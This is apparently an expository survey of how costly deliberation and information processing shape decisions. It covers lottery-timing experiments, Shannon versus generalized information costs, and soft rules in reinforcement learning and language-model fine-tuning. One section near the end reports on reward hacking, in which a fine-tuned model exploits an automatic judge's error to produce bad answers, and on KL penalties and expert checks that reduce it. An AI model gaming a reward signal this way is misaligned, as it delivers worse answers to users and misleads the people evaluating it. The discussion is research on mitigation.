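In a choice between two goods, G is the gap itself. If each second of deliberation lowers the payoff by 0.1 units, the best average time is 0.6 seconds for a gap of 2 and 1.2 seconds for a gap of 1. It then drops to 0.4 seconds for a gap of 0.5, and to less than a thousandth of a second for a gap of 0.1. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij are therefore right that slower decisions on closer options can be rational, but the argument doesn't extend to the closest pairs, where an agent that knows the options are nearly tied should simply pick one.

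Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2009) had earlier made a similar case in *The allocation of time in decision-making*. If people start with noisy estimates of value, improve them by thinking, and allocate their time optimally, they should decide faster when the gap in value between the options is relatively large. The researchers asked people 27 questions about rewards at different times, and their model explained 54% of the variation in average decision time. The fit is good, but it is weak evidence that people allocate time optimally, because people who stop deliberating at a fixed threshold would also decide faster when the gap is large.

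In their own experiment, Hausfeld and Resnjanskij varied the cost of time directly. They gave 112 students in Konstanz 180 choices between two lotteries, with at most 15 seconds for each. Each choice came with a time account of €3, which shrank at a rate that depended on the student's group. The researchers estimated each student's attitude to risk to work out which lottery was better for that student.

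| Charge per second | Average decision time | Predicted chance of choosing the better lottery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.05 s | 71% |
| 10 cents | 1.77 s | 67% |
| 30 cents | 1.70 s | 67% |
| 100 cents | 1.30 s | 62% |

In the raw data, each extra second was associated with a 1.4-percentage-point lower chance of picking the better lottery, because difficult pairs took longer and also led to more mistakes. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij used the randomly assigned charges for time to separate the effect of time from that of difficulty, and found that an extra second raised the chance by 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points. People spent less time deciding when the charge was higher.

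A rational agent would do this, but so would many agents that are far from optimal. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij acknowledge that their model doesn't determine exactly how long people should have taken. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that if the cost of time can change in any way during a decision, every stopping rule is optimal for some pattern of costs. A test of rationality therefore has to restrict what that cost can be.

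In a doctoral thesis at Caltech, Rahul Bhui proposed requiring only that a person's behavior imply a consistent value for their time. That value may differ between people, but it shouldn't change just because the task gets harder or the reward gets larger. Bhui tested this in two online experiments on visual judgments. Nearly half of the participants didn't seem to adjust optimally to changes in difficulty, and most didn't seem to respond to changes in the reward at all.

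The same check raises doubts about the lottery experiment. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij fitted a drift-diffusion model to each group. If the students' thresholds were optimal, the fitted values imply that each second of deliberation cost 6% of the gain from picking the better lottery in the group with no charge, and 12%, 14% and 15% in the other three groups. Raising the charge from zero to 10 cents added 6 percentage points to the implied cost, but raising it from 10 cents to $1 added only 3 more. The calculation is rough because it treats all the pairs in a group as equally difficult, but the students seem to have responded more to whether there was a charge than to its size.

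### Finding out that a choice is close

A person choosing between two lotteries usually doesn't know the gap in value between them and has to spend time estimating it. Suppose the gap is 2 in half of an agent's choices and 0.1 in the other half. If the running total of evidence is within 0.5 of zero after one second, there is an 86% chance that the choice is a near tie. The agent can then stop, but it has already spent a second finding out that the choice wasn't worth that much time. This rule would also miss most near ties, because noise takes the total outside that range in 62% of them.

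People have some information about the stakes almost immediately. Two snacks that cost €2 each are unlikely to differ in value by more than a few euros, however hard it is to choose between them. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij found that people made fewer errors when the payoffs were larger, and they interpret this as a sign that people learn early how much is at stake.

Difficulty is a less reliable sign that the options are nearly equal. The LessWrong post *If a choice is hard, that means the alternatives are around equally balanced, right?* discusses the familiar argument that if you can't decide, the options must be about equally good, so you may as well flip a coin. This argument works only if the person has already seen good evidence. A patient may be unable to choose between two treatments because they are equally effective, or because nobody has explained what they do. In the second case,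 one treatment could be far better, and asking the doctor a few questions would help much more than flipping a coin.

Some long deliberation is reasonable when people don't know how much the options differ in utility, but not all of it is, because an agent can follow a falling threshold without knowing the difference. Olschewski, Mullett and Stewart compared people with that standard in *Optimal Allocation of Time in Risky Choices under Opportunity Costs*. In two experiments, people rated risky lotteries and chose between them, while the researchers varied the cost of time and what people knew in advance about the difference in utility. People responded to the cost of time, but they didn't stop soon enough when they had no information about the difference.

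The cut-offs that Oud and colleagues imposed support the same conclusion. A time limit can be applied without knowing in advance which problems are close, so people could have set themselves a similar limit and earned more. They may not have known what limit to set, though, and working that out also takes time or experience.

People may try to judge a problem's difficulty first instead of lowering their threshold as time passes. In *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes*, Khodadadi and colleagues (2017) gave people problems of mixed difficulty, with no cue to how hard each one was. The best strategy was to use one falling threshold for all of them. According to their fitted model, people instead tried to detect each problem's difficulty and then chose a threshold to match.

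Researchers disagree about whether people demand less evidence when they notice that the options are close. In a 2020 experiment, Vassena and colleagues gave people 750 milliseconds to choose between two pairs of pictures whose values they had learned. They argued that people should demand less evidence when the pairs were close in value, since they could otherwise miss the deadline and earn nothing. *Phantom controllers* argues that fitting the wrong model to people's choices can create the illusion of such adjustments.

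A deadline matters most when failing to choose is much worse than either option. In *Buridan's Principle*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport describes being unable to decide for a fraction of a second whether to stop at a traffic light that has just turned yellow. He suspects that some drivers hit telephone poles because they can't decide in time whether to go left or right. Even if both sides are equally safe, the driver has to pick one in time to avoid the pole.

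### Choosing faster when both options are good

Honeybees can face nearly equal options when a swarm leaves its hive and has to agree on a new nest site. Scouts that have found a good site advertise it with a dance, which recruits more scouts. If two sites are equally good, support could stay evenly divided while the swarm hangs from a branch, exposed to the weather. In 2012 Thomas Seeley and colleagues gave swarms a choice of two identical nest boxes. Scouts from one box butted their heads against bees dancing for the other and made a short beep, which encouraged the dancers to stop. In the researchers' mathematical model, this inhibition breaks the deadlock, and the swarm settles on one site by chance.

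In a 2013 paper, Darren Pais and colleagues analyzed the model further and found that the outcome depends on how good the sites are. The swarm quickly settles on one if both are good enough, but remains undecided if both are poor, which gives scouts time to find something better. This resembles Simon's satisficing, although no single bee has to set an aspiration level or compare the two sites. The model predicts this difference in speed, but Seeley's experiment with identical boxes didn't test it.

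In 2018, Angelo Pirrone and colleagues had people judge which of two patches was brighter and monkeys choose between two rewards. When the two options were equal, people decided faster if both patches were brighter, and monkeys decided faster if both rewards were more valuable. The simple drift-diffusion model predicts no difference in speed, because it uses only the gap between the options, which is zero whenever they are equal.

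The monkeys could have chosen faster because waiting lost them more reward. If a reward loses 1% of its value with each second of waiting, an animal choosing between two rewards of 100 units loses one unit per second, while one choosing between two rewards of 10 loses only a tenth of a unit. An animal should therefore require less evidence when the rewards are large. But if larger rewards or brighter patches also produce noisier signals, the running total of evidence will reach the threshold sooner even if the threshold stays fixed. When the two options are equal, doubling the noise cuts the average decision time to a quarter.

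## Is Shannon information the right measure of processing cost?

Most of the models so far subtract a fixed amount from the agent's payoff for every unit of mutual information. Economists call the total deduction the Shannon cost. The amount per unit is its only adjustable parameter, so an experimenter who measures a person's accuracy once can predict it for other stakes, starting odds and sets of states.

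### Three predictions

Suppose a screen shows 100 balls, and it is equally likely that 49 or 51 of them are red. A person earns w points for saying which and nothing for a wrong answer. The two answers have equal defaults here, so dividing the soft rule's weight for the right answer by its weight for the wrong one gives

$$\frac{\pi(\text{right})}{\pi(\text{wrong})}=\frac{e^{\beta w}}{e^{0}}=e^{\beta w}$$

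Every extra point therefore multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor. If someone's odds of being right are 2 to 1 for 5 points, they must be 4 to 1 for 10 points and 256 to 1 for 40.

The Shannon cost also predicts what people believe when they choose. Suppose that someone facing even odds looks until they are 80% sure of one answer or the other. If the starting probability of 51 red balls rises to 60%, they should still stop at 80% sure either way, but they will now answer "51" two thirds of the time instead of half. If the starting probability is 85%, they should answer "51" without looking, because they are already surer than they would have become by looking.

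Finally, the formula does not account for how similar two states look. If one answer is right for 41 to 50 red balls and the other for 51 to 60, it predicts that people will make as many mistakes with 41 red balls as with 50.

### Tests with colored balls

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (2023), Dean and Neligh tested all three predictions on students in New York. Their 2018 working paper describes four experiments with screens of 100 red and blue balls. The students had no time limit, so any of them could get every answer right by counting the balls.

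One experiment tested whether people adjust their attention at all. The 28 participants chose between a safe option worth 50 points and a risky one worth 52 or 55 points if 51 balls were red but only 30 or 40 if 49 were. Each point added one percentage point to the chance of winning $20. When 51 balls were red, participants took the risky option 28% of the time. They took it 56% of the time in trials that also offered a third option, worth 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. If attention were fixed, adding an option could never make an existing one more popular. As in Matějka and McKay's example, the new option makes it worth checking the state. The result supports rational inattention in general, but many cost formulas besides Shannon's would predict it.

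A second group of 52 people said whether 49 or 51 balls were red, for rewards between 5 and 95 points toward a $40 prize. Each person did 50 trials at each reward.

| Reward for a right answer | Actual accuracy | Accuracy under the best-fitting Shannon cost | Price per nat that would give the actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 67% | 52% | 7 points |
| 40 points | 71% | 64% | 45 points |
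| 70 points | 72% | 73% | 74 points |
| 95 points | 75% | 79% | 86 points |

Accuracy rose with the reward, but only by 8 percentage points. A Shannon cost fitted to the 5-point trials alone would predict 99.7% accuracy at 40 points. The best single cost for all four rewards, about 72 points per nat, predicts too many mistakes at low rewards and too few at high ones. To match the data, the cost per nat would have to rise twelvefold as the reward increases.

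Averaging over people can flatten the curve of accuracy against reward, because those who always count and those who always guess both ignore the reward. But the weak response also appears within individuals. Dean and Neligh made 221 comparisons of the same person's accuracy at two different rewards. In 66 of them, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the Shannon cost predicts, and in 8 it rose significantly faster.

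An earlier experiment, reported in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy* (Caplin and Dean, 2013), found the same thing. It offered 87 people between $2 and $30 for a right answer. The task was fairly easy for 41 of them (47 or 53 red balls) and hard for the other 46 (49 or 51). In both groups, the price of information implied by people's accuracy rose with the reward. One possible reason is that $30 isn't worth 15 times as much as $2 to most people. Caplin and Dean checked this for 50 people whose choices allowed a precise estimate. The implied price rose significantly between $2 and $30 for 17 of them, and still did for 13 after correcting for each person's attitude to risk. The later experiment avoided this problem by rewarding people with points that raised their chance of winning a fixed prize.

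A fixed capacity doesn't fit either, because it implies that accuracy shouldn't rise with the reward. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed several experiments and rejected fixed capacity for judging colors, recognizing shapes and counting balls. It found no strong evidence against fixed capacity for judging angles, perhaps because extra effort doesn't help much there. In most of these tasks, people seem to fall between a constant cost per unit of information and a fixed capacity.

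The prediction about beliefs did better. Dean and Neligh had 54 people tell 47 red balls from 53 for $10, with starting probabilities of 50%, 60%, 75% and 85%. They used each person's mistakes at even odds to estimate how sure that person was when choosing. As the starting probability rose, some people should have stopped looking and always given the likelier answer. About 30% of them did, against 0% to 13% of those who should have kept looking. Among people who should have kept looking, how sure they were changed significantly in only one of six comparisons. This is weak support because some of these groups had ten people or fewer, and several other cost formulas make the same prediction.

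The last experiment gave clear evidence against the Shannon cost. In it, 23 people earned $10 for saying which side of the midpoint the number of red balls was on, with between 8 and 20 possible numbers. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points for each ball further from 50, but the formula predicts no change.

A defender of the Shannon cost could reply that people's visual estimates of the number of balls are imprecise, and that the cost applies only to what people do with those estimates. Gershman and Lak treated faint patterns similarly in their mouse study. This reply would explain the mistakes near the midpoint, but the Shannon cost would then measure only part of the cost of attention.

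### What other costs predict for a near tie

The simplest fix is to keep mutual information but penalize each additional bit more than the last. In the experiment on rewards, the best fit raises mutual information to a power of about 4.2, so doubling the information multiplies the penalty by about 19, which is close to a hard limit. The soft rule still applies, as it does with the squared penalty that best fit the policy compression experiments, but β now depends on how much information the agent uses.

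The other common repair replaces Shannon's entropy with a *generalized entropy*, which has an extra parameter, ρ. The agent still pays for the average gain in certainty, but a different formula measures certainty. For two equally likely states, an agent that earns w for a right answer chooses the accuracy r that satisfies

$$w=\frac{c}{\rho-1}\Big[\big(2(1-r)\big)^{1-\rho}-(2r)^{1-\rho}\Big]$$

As ρ approaches 1, this becomes the Shannon prediction with a processing cost of c per nat. For any ρ, c is the marginal cost at zero information. The larger ρ is, the faster the marginal cost rises as the amount of information increases.

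Dean and Neligh's data give a ρ of about 13 and a c of about 0.4 points, compared with 72 points per nat under the Shannon cost. Both formulas can be applied to the quiz contestant, with the gap between the doors as the reward for a right answer:

| Gap between the prizes | Chance of opening the better door, Shannon cost | Chance of opening the better door, generalized cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.03% | 55% |
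| 1 | 50.3% | 62% |
| 5 | 52% | 67% |
| 95 | 79% | 74% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 78% |

With one point at stake, the Shannon contestant practically ignores the clue. The other contestant takes a quick look, because the first small gain in certainty takes very little effort, and gets about a quarter of the gain that a perfect answer would bring. If people's costs are like the second contestant's, some of the attention they give to near ties is less wasteful than the Shannon cost implies. But the experiment covered only gaps between 5 and 95, so the other rows are extrapolations.

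The generalized column also describes an average over people who may differ a lot. Ui (2026), in *Information Acquisition with $\alpha$-Divergence Costs*, refitted the same data with a separate price level for each person, and the equivalent of ρ fell from about 13 to about 3. Differences between people therefore explain much of the weak response to rewards, but not all of it, since the Shannon cost requires a ρ of 1. At high accuracy, each halving of the remaining mistakes requires quadrupling the reward if ρ is 3, but only adding the same fixed amount to it under the Shannon cost.

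Some people may not have a smooth information cost. Dewan and Neligh (2020), in *Estimating information cost functions in models of rational inattention*, asked people to count between 38 and 42 dots for many different rewards. Just over half became more accurate as the reward rose. A Shannon or generalized entropy cost best fitted roughly two thirds of this group, but a fixed cost for looking best fitted about a quarter. A contestant who must pay 10 points to learn the answer should ignore the clue when the gap is below 20 and use it whenever the gap is larger, which brings back the sudden jump that the soft rule had removed.

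### When similar states are harder to separate

Neither repair explains why people confuse 50 red balls with 51 more often than with 60. To account for this, Hébert and Woodford (2021), in *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs*, divide the states into overlapping groups, or neighborhoods, and assign a cost to the information the agent gets within each. In the version that Dean and Neligh fitted, one neighborhood contains every number of red balls, and each pair of adjacent numbers forms another. An agent that always answers correctly has to respond differently to 50 and 51, so it incurs an extra cost for that pair. It can reduce this cost by making more mistakes close to the midpoint, as people do.

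This cost fits the data on similar states far better than Shannon's, but it doesn't explain the weak response to rewards. Dean and Neligh had to combine neighborhoods with either a generalized entropy or a rising cost per unit of information to fit both experiments together. The combined formula has three adjustable parameters instead of one, and the modeler has to decide which states are neighbors.

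Neither generalized entropies nor neighborhoods can account for some of the behavior in an experiment in *Attention and Social Learning* (2026). People guessed from a grid of colored balls and then saw another participant's answer. Under any cost that depends only on how beliefs change, anyone who had put effort into the grid should have kept their own guess even if the other answer contradicted it. Some people who had spent at least ten seconds on the grid switched anyway. This makes sense if looking gets more tiring as it goes on, because a person may start counting, lose track and decide to trust someone else. Costs of this kind can't include that fatigue.

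### Bits, hours and joules

A more basic objection is that mutual information measures neither time nor energy. Suppose a medical test takes an hour and tells two conditions apart with 75% accuracy. If the conditions are equally likely, one test provides 0.19 bits. A second, independent test doubles the time but raises the total information by only 76%, to 0.33 bits. If the doctor is already 99% sure of the diagnosis, a single test still takes an hour but provides less than 0.01 bits.

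*The Cost of Information* (2018) derives a formula from the assumption that two independent tests should cost twice as much as one. The formula has a separate cost for each pair of states, so it can treat similar states as harder to tell apart. *Experimental Cost of Information* (2022) shows that costs defined on beliefs, including Shannon's, often conflict with any model that starts from the cost of running experiments.

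This is a strong objection to using the Shannon cost for tests, surveys or oil wells. It matters less for attention, where the information is already in front of the agent and recognizing something expected may take less work.

In *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, Gottwald and Braun (2019) describe deliberation as a series of *elementary computations*, each of which moves some probability from one option to another that is at least as likely. An agent that starts with three equally likely options might first shift some probability from the third to the first, then some from the second to the first, and continue until only the first remains. Any quantity that increases with every such step can serve as the cost of deliberation, such as time, energy, or the number of comparisons or random samples.

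Bits meet this requirement, but so do many other measures, and they can rank the same agents differently. Suppose one agent has narrowed three options to probabilities of 70%, 15% and 15%, and another to 50%, 50% and 0%. No series of elementary computations leads from either result to the other. The second agent has less uncertainty left by Shannon's entropy, with 1 bit compared with the first agent's 1.18. But the first agent is more certain if we measure certainty by the chance that two independent choices by the same agent would match, which is 53.5% for the first agent and 50% for the second. So we can't say which agent has done more work until we know what resource the work uses.

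Relative entropy is still special because it adds up exactly when an agent splits a decision into stages, such as choosing a type of restaurant and then a particular one. Gottwald and Braun show that for the other measures in a broad family, the stages can add up to less than the undivided decision, so an agent can save resources by dividing the decision well. They suggest that relative entropy may therefore represent the resources still needed when no better strategy can reduce them.

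Searching a list shows the difference between this minimum and the actual work. Checking 1,024 names one by one takes about 512 checks on average. If the list is in alphabetical order, a search that halves it each time needs 10 checks, which is log₂ 1,024. The number of bits is the same for both searches. This number is a good benchmark for the best possible method, but it predicts how long a real agent takes only if we know how close the agent's method comes to it.

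### Few bits, hard computation

Finding the best compressed policy can also take more work than finding the best action. Once the traveler knows the weather, picking the best coat means comparing three numbers. Finding the best soft policy took more than 20 rounds of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, and each round used the value of every coat in both kinds of weather. It seems odd to assume that an agent with limited resources solves the harder problem.

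One reply is that an agent that will use the policy thousands of times has to solve this problem only once, and learning or natural selection may find the policy without solving any equations. For a single decision with a given default, rejection sampling also avoids the calculation. These replies are convincing for familiar problems but weaker when the agent has to interpret something new.

*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) shows that a signal containing very little information can still be hard to process. Suppose a traveler has the complete code of a weather program that outputs one of two forecasts, but no table of how often each forecast is right. The forecast contains at most 1 bit. Liu proves, under a standard assumption in computer science, that no method can find the best action for every such program in a time that stays manageable as the program gets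 longer, unless one action is best whatever the weather. This is partly because a program can leave two actions so close in expected utility that choosing between them takes extremely precise probabilities.

Tolerating a somewhat worse result can save a lot of information without making the computation manageable. Suppose the right coat is worth 10, the wrong one 1, and a medium one 6 in any weather. Always packing the medium coat guarantees 60% of the best achievable value without reading the forecast. Liu's theorem implies that no efficient method can guarantee even 61% after every forecast from every possible program, again under a standard assumption.

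The problem becomes manageable if the agent may occasionally fail and there aren't too many possible forecasts. The agent can then run the program many times in simulated cold and warm weather and see which coat did best in the runs that produced the forecast it received. Liu's results also concern the hardest programs anyone could write, and most real forecasts are probably much easier to interpret. Still, a small number of bits doesn't prove that a decision is easy. Strict optimality faces the same difficulty, so this isn't a reason to prefer it to a soft rule.

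### One decision at a time

Shannon's limits apply to long series of messages, which a sender can code together, but people often have to make decisions one at a time. In *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, Caplin and colleagues note that the link between mutual information and the rate of information flow assumes optimal coding.

Suppose a contestant plays three games with two doors each, and a helper who knows all the answers can send one yes-or-no signal. If the helper uses it to give the answer to one game, the contestant is right 67% of the time on average. The helper can do better by signaling whether the better door is on the left or the right in most of the games. The contestant then opens the door on that side in every game and is right 75% of the time on average. Shannon's limit for a third of a bit per game is about 83%, but the helper can get close to it only by coding a very large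 number of games together, and the contestant can't start until the helper has seen the answers to all of them.

The formula can therefore make a single decision look easier than it is, at least for an agent that gets its information through exact yes-or-no signals. But a brief glance at a screen can provide a noisy hint worth a fraction of a bit without any coding. In *Rational Inattention and Sequential Information Sampling*, Hébert and Woodford model an agent that gathers evidence continuously and decides when to stop. They show that in a broad class of cases, the agent chooses as if it faced a single information cost, and that this cost can be mutual information. So the Shannon cost can describe one decision made on its own. But the same process leads to neighborhood-based costs if evidence that separates similar states is harder to get, so it gives no particular reason to prefer Shannon's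 formula.

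## What do soft and tolerance-based rules do for artificial agents?

Researchers have to infer from behavior how hard it is for a person to process information, but the designer of an artificial agent decides what to penalize. Designers use soft and tolerance-based rules for several reasons, and different reasons often lead to the same formula.

| Reason | Why not always take the action that looks best? |
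|---|---|
| Limited bandwidth or computing | The agent can't process enough to identify it |
| Faster learning | Finding it takes too many trials |
| Exploration | Another action may turn out to be better |
| Robustness to change | It may stop being the best |
| Staying close to a reference model | The measure of "best" may be wrong |

Only the first two reasons depend on the resources needed to process information. An agent with unlimited processing power could still need a soft rule for any of the other three.

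### Choosing what to learn

An agent that doesn't have time to find the best option can do better by looking for one that is close to the best. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, simulated an agent choosing among 5,000 slot machines whose average payoffs could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent had 1,000 plays, too few to try every machine. It used a version of Thompson sampling that aimed for the lowest-numbered machine within ε of the best, which is ordinary Thompson sampling when ε is zero. As ε increased from zero, the total loss fell rapidly and then rose again, so the agent did best with an intermediate tolerance.

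As with an impatient agent, the best tolerance balances the number of plays used for searching against a small loss on every later play. If a single play revealed a machine's average payoff, an agent with a tolerance of 0.03 would lose about 31 units over 1,000 plays. It would lose about 55 with a tolerance of either 0.1 or 0.01, and over 300 with a tolerance of 0.001. With 100,000 plays, the best tolerance would be about 0.003.

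A designer often doesn't know enough about the payoffs to work this out beforehand. Arumugam and Van Roy's learner in *Deciding What to Learn* therefore calculates its own target. In each round, it looks for the target action Ã that minimizes

$$I(E;\tilde A)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(U(A^*)-U(\tilde A))^2\big],$$

where E is the unknown environment, A\* is the best machine and U is a machine's average payoff. The first term is the information the agent needs to identify its target, and the second is the squared loss from settling for that target.

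To find the target, the learner draws 64 plausible environments from its current beliefs and runs the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm on them. This gives a soft rule for each environment and a shared default favoring machines that do well in many of them. The learner then picks one of the environments at random, draws a machine from that environment's soft rule, plays it and updates its beliefs. As β grows, the method turns into Thompson sampling.

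Squaring the loss makes this soft rule behave much like a tolerance. When β is 100, a machine that trails the best one by 0.01 loses only 1% of its weight, but one that trails by 0.3 has its weight divided by about 8,000. The dividing line between small and large gaps is around 1/√β, or 0.1 here.

Arumugam and Van Roy prove that with a suitable β, the expected total loss over T rounds is at most

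$$2\sqrt{\Gamma\,T\,I(E;\tilde A)}+2T\varepsilon$$

for every possible target, where ε is the target's typical loss per round (its root mean square) and Γ limits how much squared loss the agent incurs per unit of information. The suitable β is T/Γ, so an agent with 100 times as many rounds should be ten times less tolerant. The corresponding bound for Thompson sampling has no factor of 2. The new guarantee is therefore better only if some target takes less than a quarter as much information as the best machine and loses very little.

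In simulations with up to 250 machines, some settings of β found the best machine more efficiently than Thompson sampling did. This is possible because a target can allow small losses and still exclude the second-best machine. The right β depends on the gap between the top two machines, which the designer doesn't know. A version that adjusts β during learning did clearly better than a fixed β when machines paid all or nothing, but only slightly better when payoffs were normally distributed.

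These methods reduce the number of trials needed, but not the amount of computing. With 250 machines, the learner may update 1.6 million probabilities before a single trial. That much computing is worthwhile when each trial means treating a patient or risking a robot's fall, but not in a fast simulator. Lu and colleagues likewise note that the bottleneck is usually computing in simulated environments and data in real ones.

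### Entropy bonuses and mutual-information penalties

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, the most common soft rule comes from an *entropy bonus*. The agent gets extra reward for unpredictable behavior, in proportion to the entropy of its choice in each state. With K actions,

$$H(\pi(\cdot|s))=\ln K-D_{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\text{uniform}\big],$$

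so the bonus has the same effect as a penalty for departing from a uniform default. A mutual-information penalty uses the agent's own average behavior as the default instead.

Suppose a robot in a corridor can move in four directions, and forward is always worth one unit more than each of the others. An entropy bonus of 0.5 units per nat makes the robot go forward 71% of the time. The robot always goes forward under a mutual-information penalty, because doing so requires no information about the state. If the robot instead needed each direction equally often, its average behavior would be uniform and the two methods would agree.

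*Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* (Leibfried and Grau-Moya, 2019) builds the second kind of penalty into a learning algorithm for simulated robots. The algorithm was competitive with other methods of the time and did better than soft actor-critic, a leading method with an entropy bonus, on tasks such as controlling a four-legged robot. The paper describes the policy as a channel of limited capacity between states and actions. However, nothing in the simulation limits how much of the state the controller can read, so the result is evidence that the penalty helps learning but not that it saves bandwidth.

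One likely benefit is better exploration. *A space of goals* (2021) explains that an entropy bonus limits how well an agent can explore by spreading its trials evenly over all actions, whereas a learned default shifts them toward the actions that matter. The penalty for departing from the default can start high and fall during training.

*Guided Policy Exploration for Markov Decision Processes using an Uncertainty-Based Value-of-Information Criterion* (Sledge, Emigh and Príncipe, 2018) also recommends starting with few bits. The agent then treats many situations alike, so it has fewer policies to search, and it makes finer distinctions later. This reverses the usual practice of exploring heavily at first and less later. In versions of the video games Centipede and Crossy Road, the agent found good policies in fewer attempts than agents that explored at random. But it also sought out situations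 whose outcomes it couldn't yet predict, which may account for much of the improvement.

An agent that makes random choices only to explore should stop making them once it has learned enough, but an agent with a permanent processing limit should keep using a soft rule.

### When the environment changes

Wu and Sims, whose model of thinking time appeared earlier, also tested whether a penalty on policy complexity helps an agent cope with change. Their algorithm, MI-SARSA, adds the penalty to a standard learning method called SARSA. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the total future reward from each action in each state. After each move, it does the following:

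1. It shifts its default p(a) slightly toward the action it just took.
2. It subtracts the action's policy cost, times the price, from the reward r:

$$\hat r=r-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\pi(a|s)}{p(a)}$$

3. It chooses its next action a′ in the new state s′ by a softmax over its current estimates.
4. It moves Q(s,a) a small step toward r̂ + γQ(s′,a′), where γ is the weight on the next step relative to the present one.

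Wu and Sims use β for the penalty on information, the inverse of its usual meaning, so their highest setting, 5, subtracts 5 units of reward per nat.

The softmax in step 3 has its own temperature τ, which makes choices random even when information is free. If the estimates settle, the policy is proportional to

$$\big[p(a)\,e^{\beta U(s,a)}\big]^{1/(1+\beta\tau)},$$

where U includes future rewards. This is the soft rule with a learned default, flattened by the exponent. When τ equals the price, the exponent is one half, and odds of 16 to 1 become 4 to 1. The agent with no information penalty is therefore an ordinary softmax agent, not a strict optimizer.

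Wu and Sims used two grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, an 8×8 grid, the agent loses 1 unit per step, gains 10 at the goal and loses 10 if it falls into a hole. In Cliff Walking, a 4×12 grid, the agent loses 1 unit per step and 100 if it steps off the cliff. In both worlds, agents with more complex policies earned more.

To test how the agents handled change, Wu and Sims made 20 versions of each world. The new lakes had holes in different places, and the new cliff worlds had three deadly monsters. Each agent spent 100 attempts in one version before moving to the next. Wu and Sims repeated this 50 times for each of 51 penalty settings between 0 and 5. They measured the drop in performance at each change by comparing the first 20 attempts in the new version with the last 20 in the old one.

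Agents with a low penalty did much worse just after the world changed. The drop shrank as the penalty rose, and at high penalties performance sometimes improved. Wu and Sims caution that this improvement may only mean that the agents were still learning when the change came. In both worlds, the return over the last 20 attempts in each version fell steadily as the penalty rose.

They interpret the smaller drop as robustness, but it can also mean that the agent was earning less before the change. If one agent falls from 5 units to −5 and another from −10 to −11, the second has the smaller drop but does worse before and after. We could conclude that the penalty helps only if the penalized agents earned more in the first attempts after a change, or over all 100. The experiment also didn't include an agent with an entropy bonus, so we can't tell whether the learned default matters or any softness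 would have the same effect.

### Staying close to a reference model

Developers often fine-tune language models to give answers that people or another model score highly. They usually maximize the score minus a penalty on relative entropy from the original model. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, show that the solution is the soft rule, with the original model as the default and the score as the utility. According to *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026), the penalty preserves what the model already knows and limits *reward hacking*, in which a model gets high scores for answers that aren't really good. The penalty doesn't save computation, because the fine-tuned model uses the same amount per word however far it has moved from the original.

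Dandapanthula and colleagues analyze a simplified case of reward hacking. Suppose the original model gives a bad answer once in 1,000 times, and the automatic judge mistakenly scores bad answers one unit higher than good ones. The judge looks reliable, because it is right about 99.9% of the model's usual output. After fine-tuning, the share of bad answers depends on the penalty:

| Penalty per nat | Share of bad answers |
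|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 96% |

Strict optimization would give only bad answers. The soft rule helps here because the utilities are wrong, which would be just as much of a problem if information were free. The rule also slows improvement where the judge is right, so correcting the judge is better if feasible. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose having experts check answers that the fine-tuned model might come to favor, instead of the original model's typical answers. In tests on clinical notes and on flattery, this reduced reward hacking, while checking typical answers did not.

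In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak and Perez (2022) interpret the same formula as a belief update. The original model is the prior, the score is the evidence, and the fine-tuned model is the result of combining them. They point out that maximizing the score alone makes the model collapse onto a narrow set of answers.

It is less clear how well relative entropy measures the loss of old abilities. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that fine-tuned models forgot more the further they had moved from the original on the new task, and that reinforcement learning tends to reach solutions close to the original even without an explicit constraint. But *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between distance and forgetting, and some models moved further yet forgot less.

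*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) notes that several groups have reported better results with no penalty. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) warns that training without any constraint often leads to incoherent output, but also says that the penalty hinders a model that has to change a lot. The penalty should matter less where a program can check the answers, as in much of mathematics, because the score has fewer mistakes for the model to exploit.

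### Limits on reasoning tokens

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often limit its length in tokens (words or pieces of words). Every token takes time and electricity, so the limit is a processing budget, but it is measured in tokens rather than Shannon bits. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) measured how much summaries written by one model for another reveal about the original document, and found that larger models conveyed more bits per token.

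Accuracy can also fall as tokens increase, whereas the utility-information curve never falls. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), extra tokens helped a lot at first, but beyond 12,000 they lowered accuracy. Accuracy peaked at about 1,500 tokens on easy problems, while hard ones benefited from up to about 8,000. The experiment made models continue by adding "Wait" whenever they would have stopped early, which may have caused some of the decline.

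*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) found that 256 tokens of reasoning were enough on two sets of routine math problems. But *The Coupling Tax* (2026) found that a 512-token limit on reasoning and answer combined cut one small model's accuracy to 57%, compared with 93% when it answered without reasoning first. When a model finished within the limit, it was right 99% of the time, compared with 32% when it was cut off. An agent that can't foresee when it will have to stop needs an acceptable answer ready early, and these models often didn't have one.

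*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tightened the limit for six models and found that those that reasoned more concisely tended to lose less accuracy. A loose limit may not affect a model. The models in *ReasonLab* (2026) used only 7% to 20% of a medium allowance, so raising it was unlikely to change their behavior.

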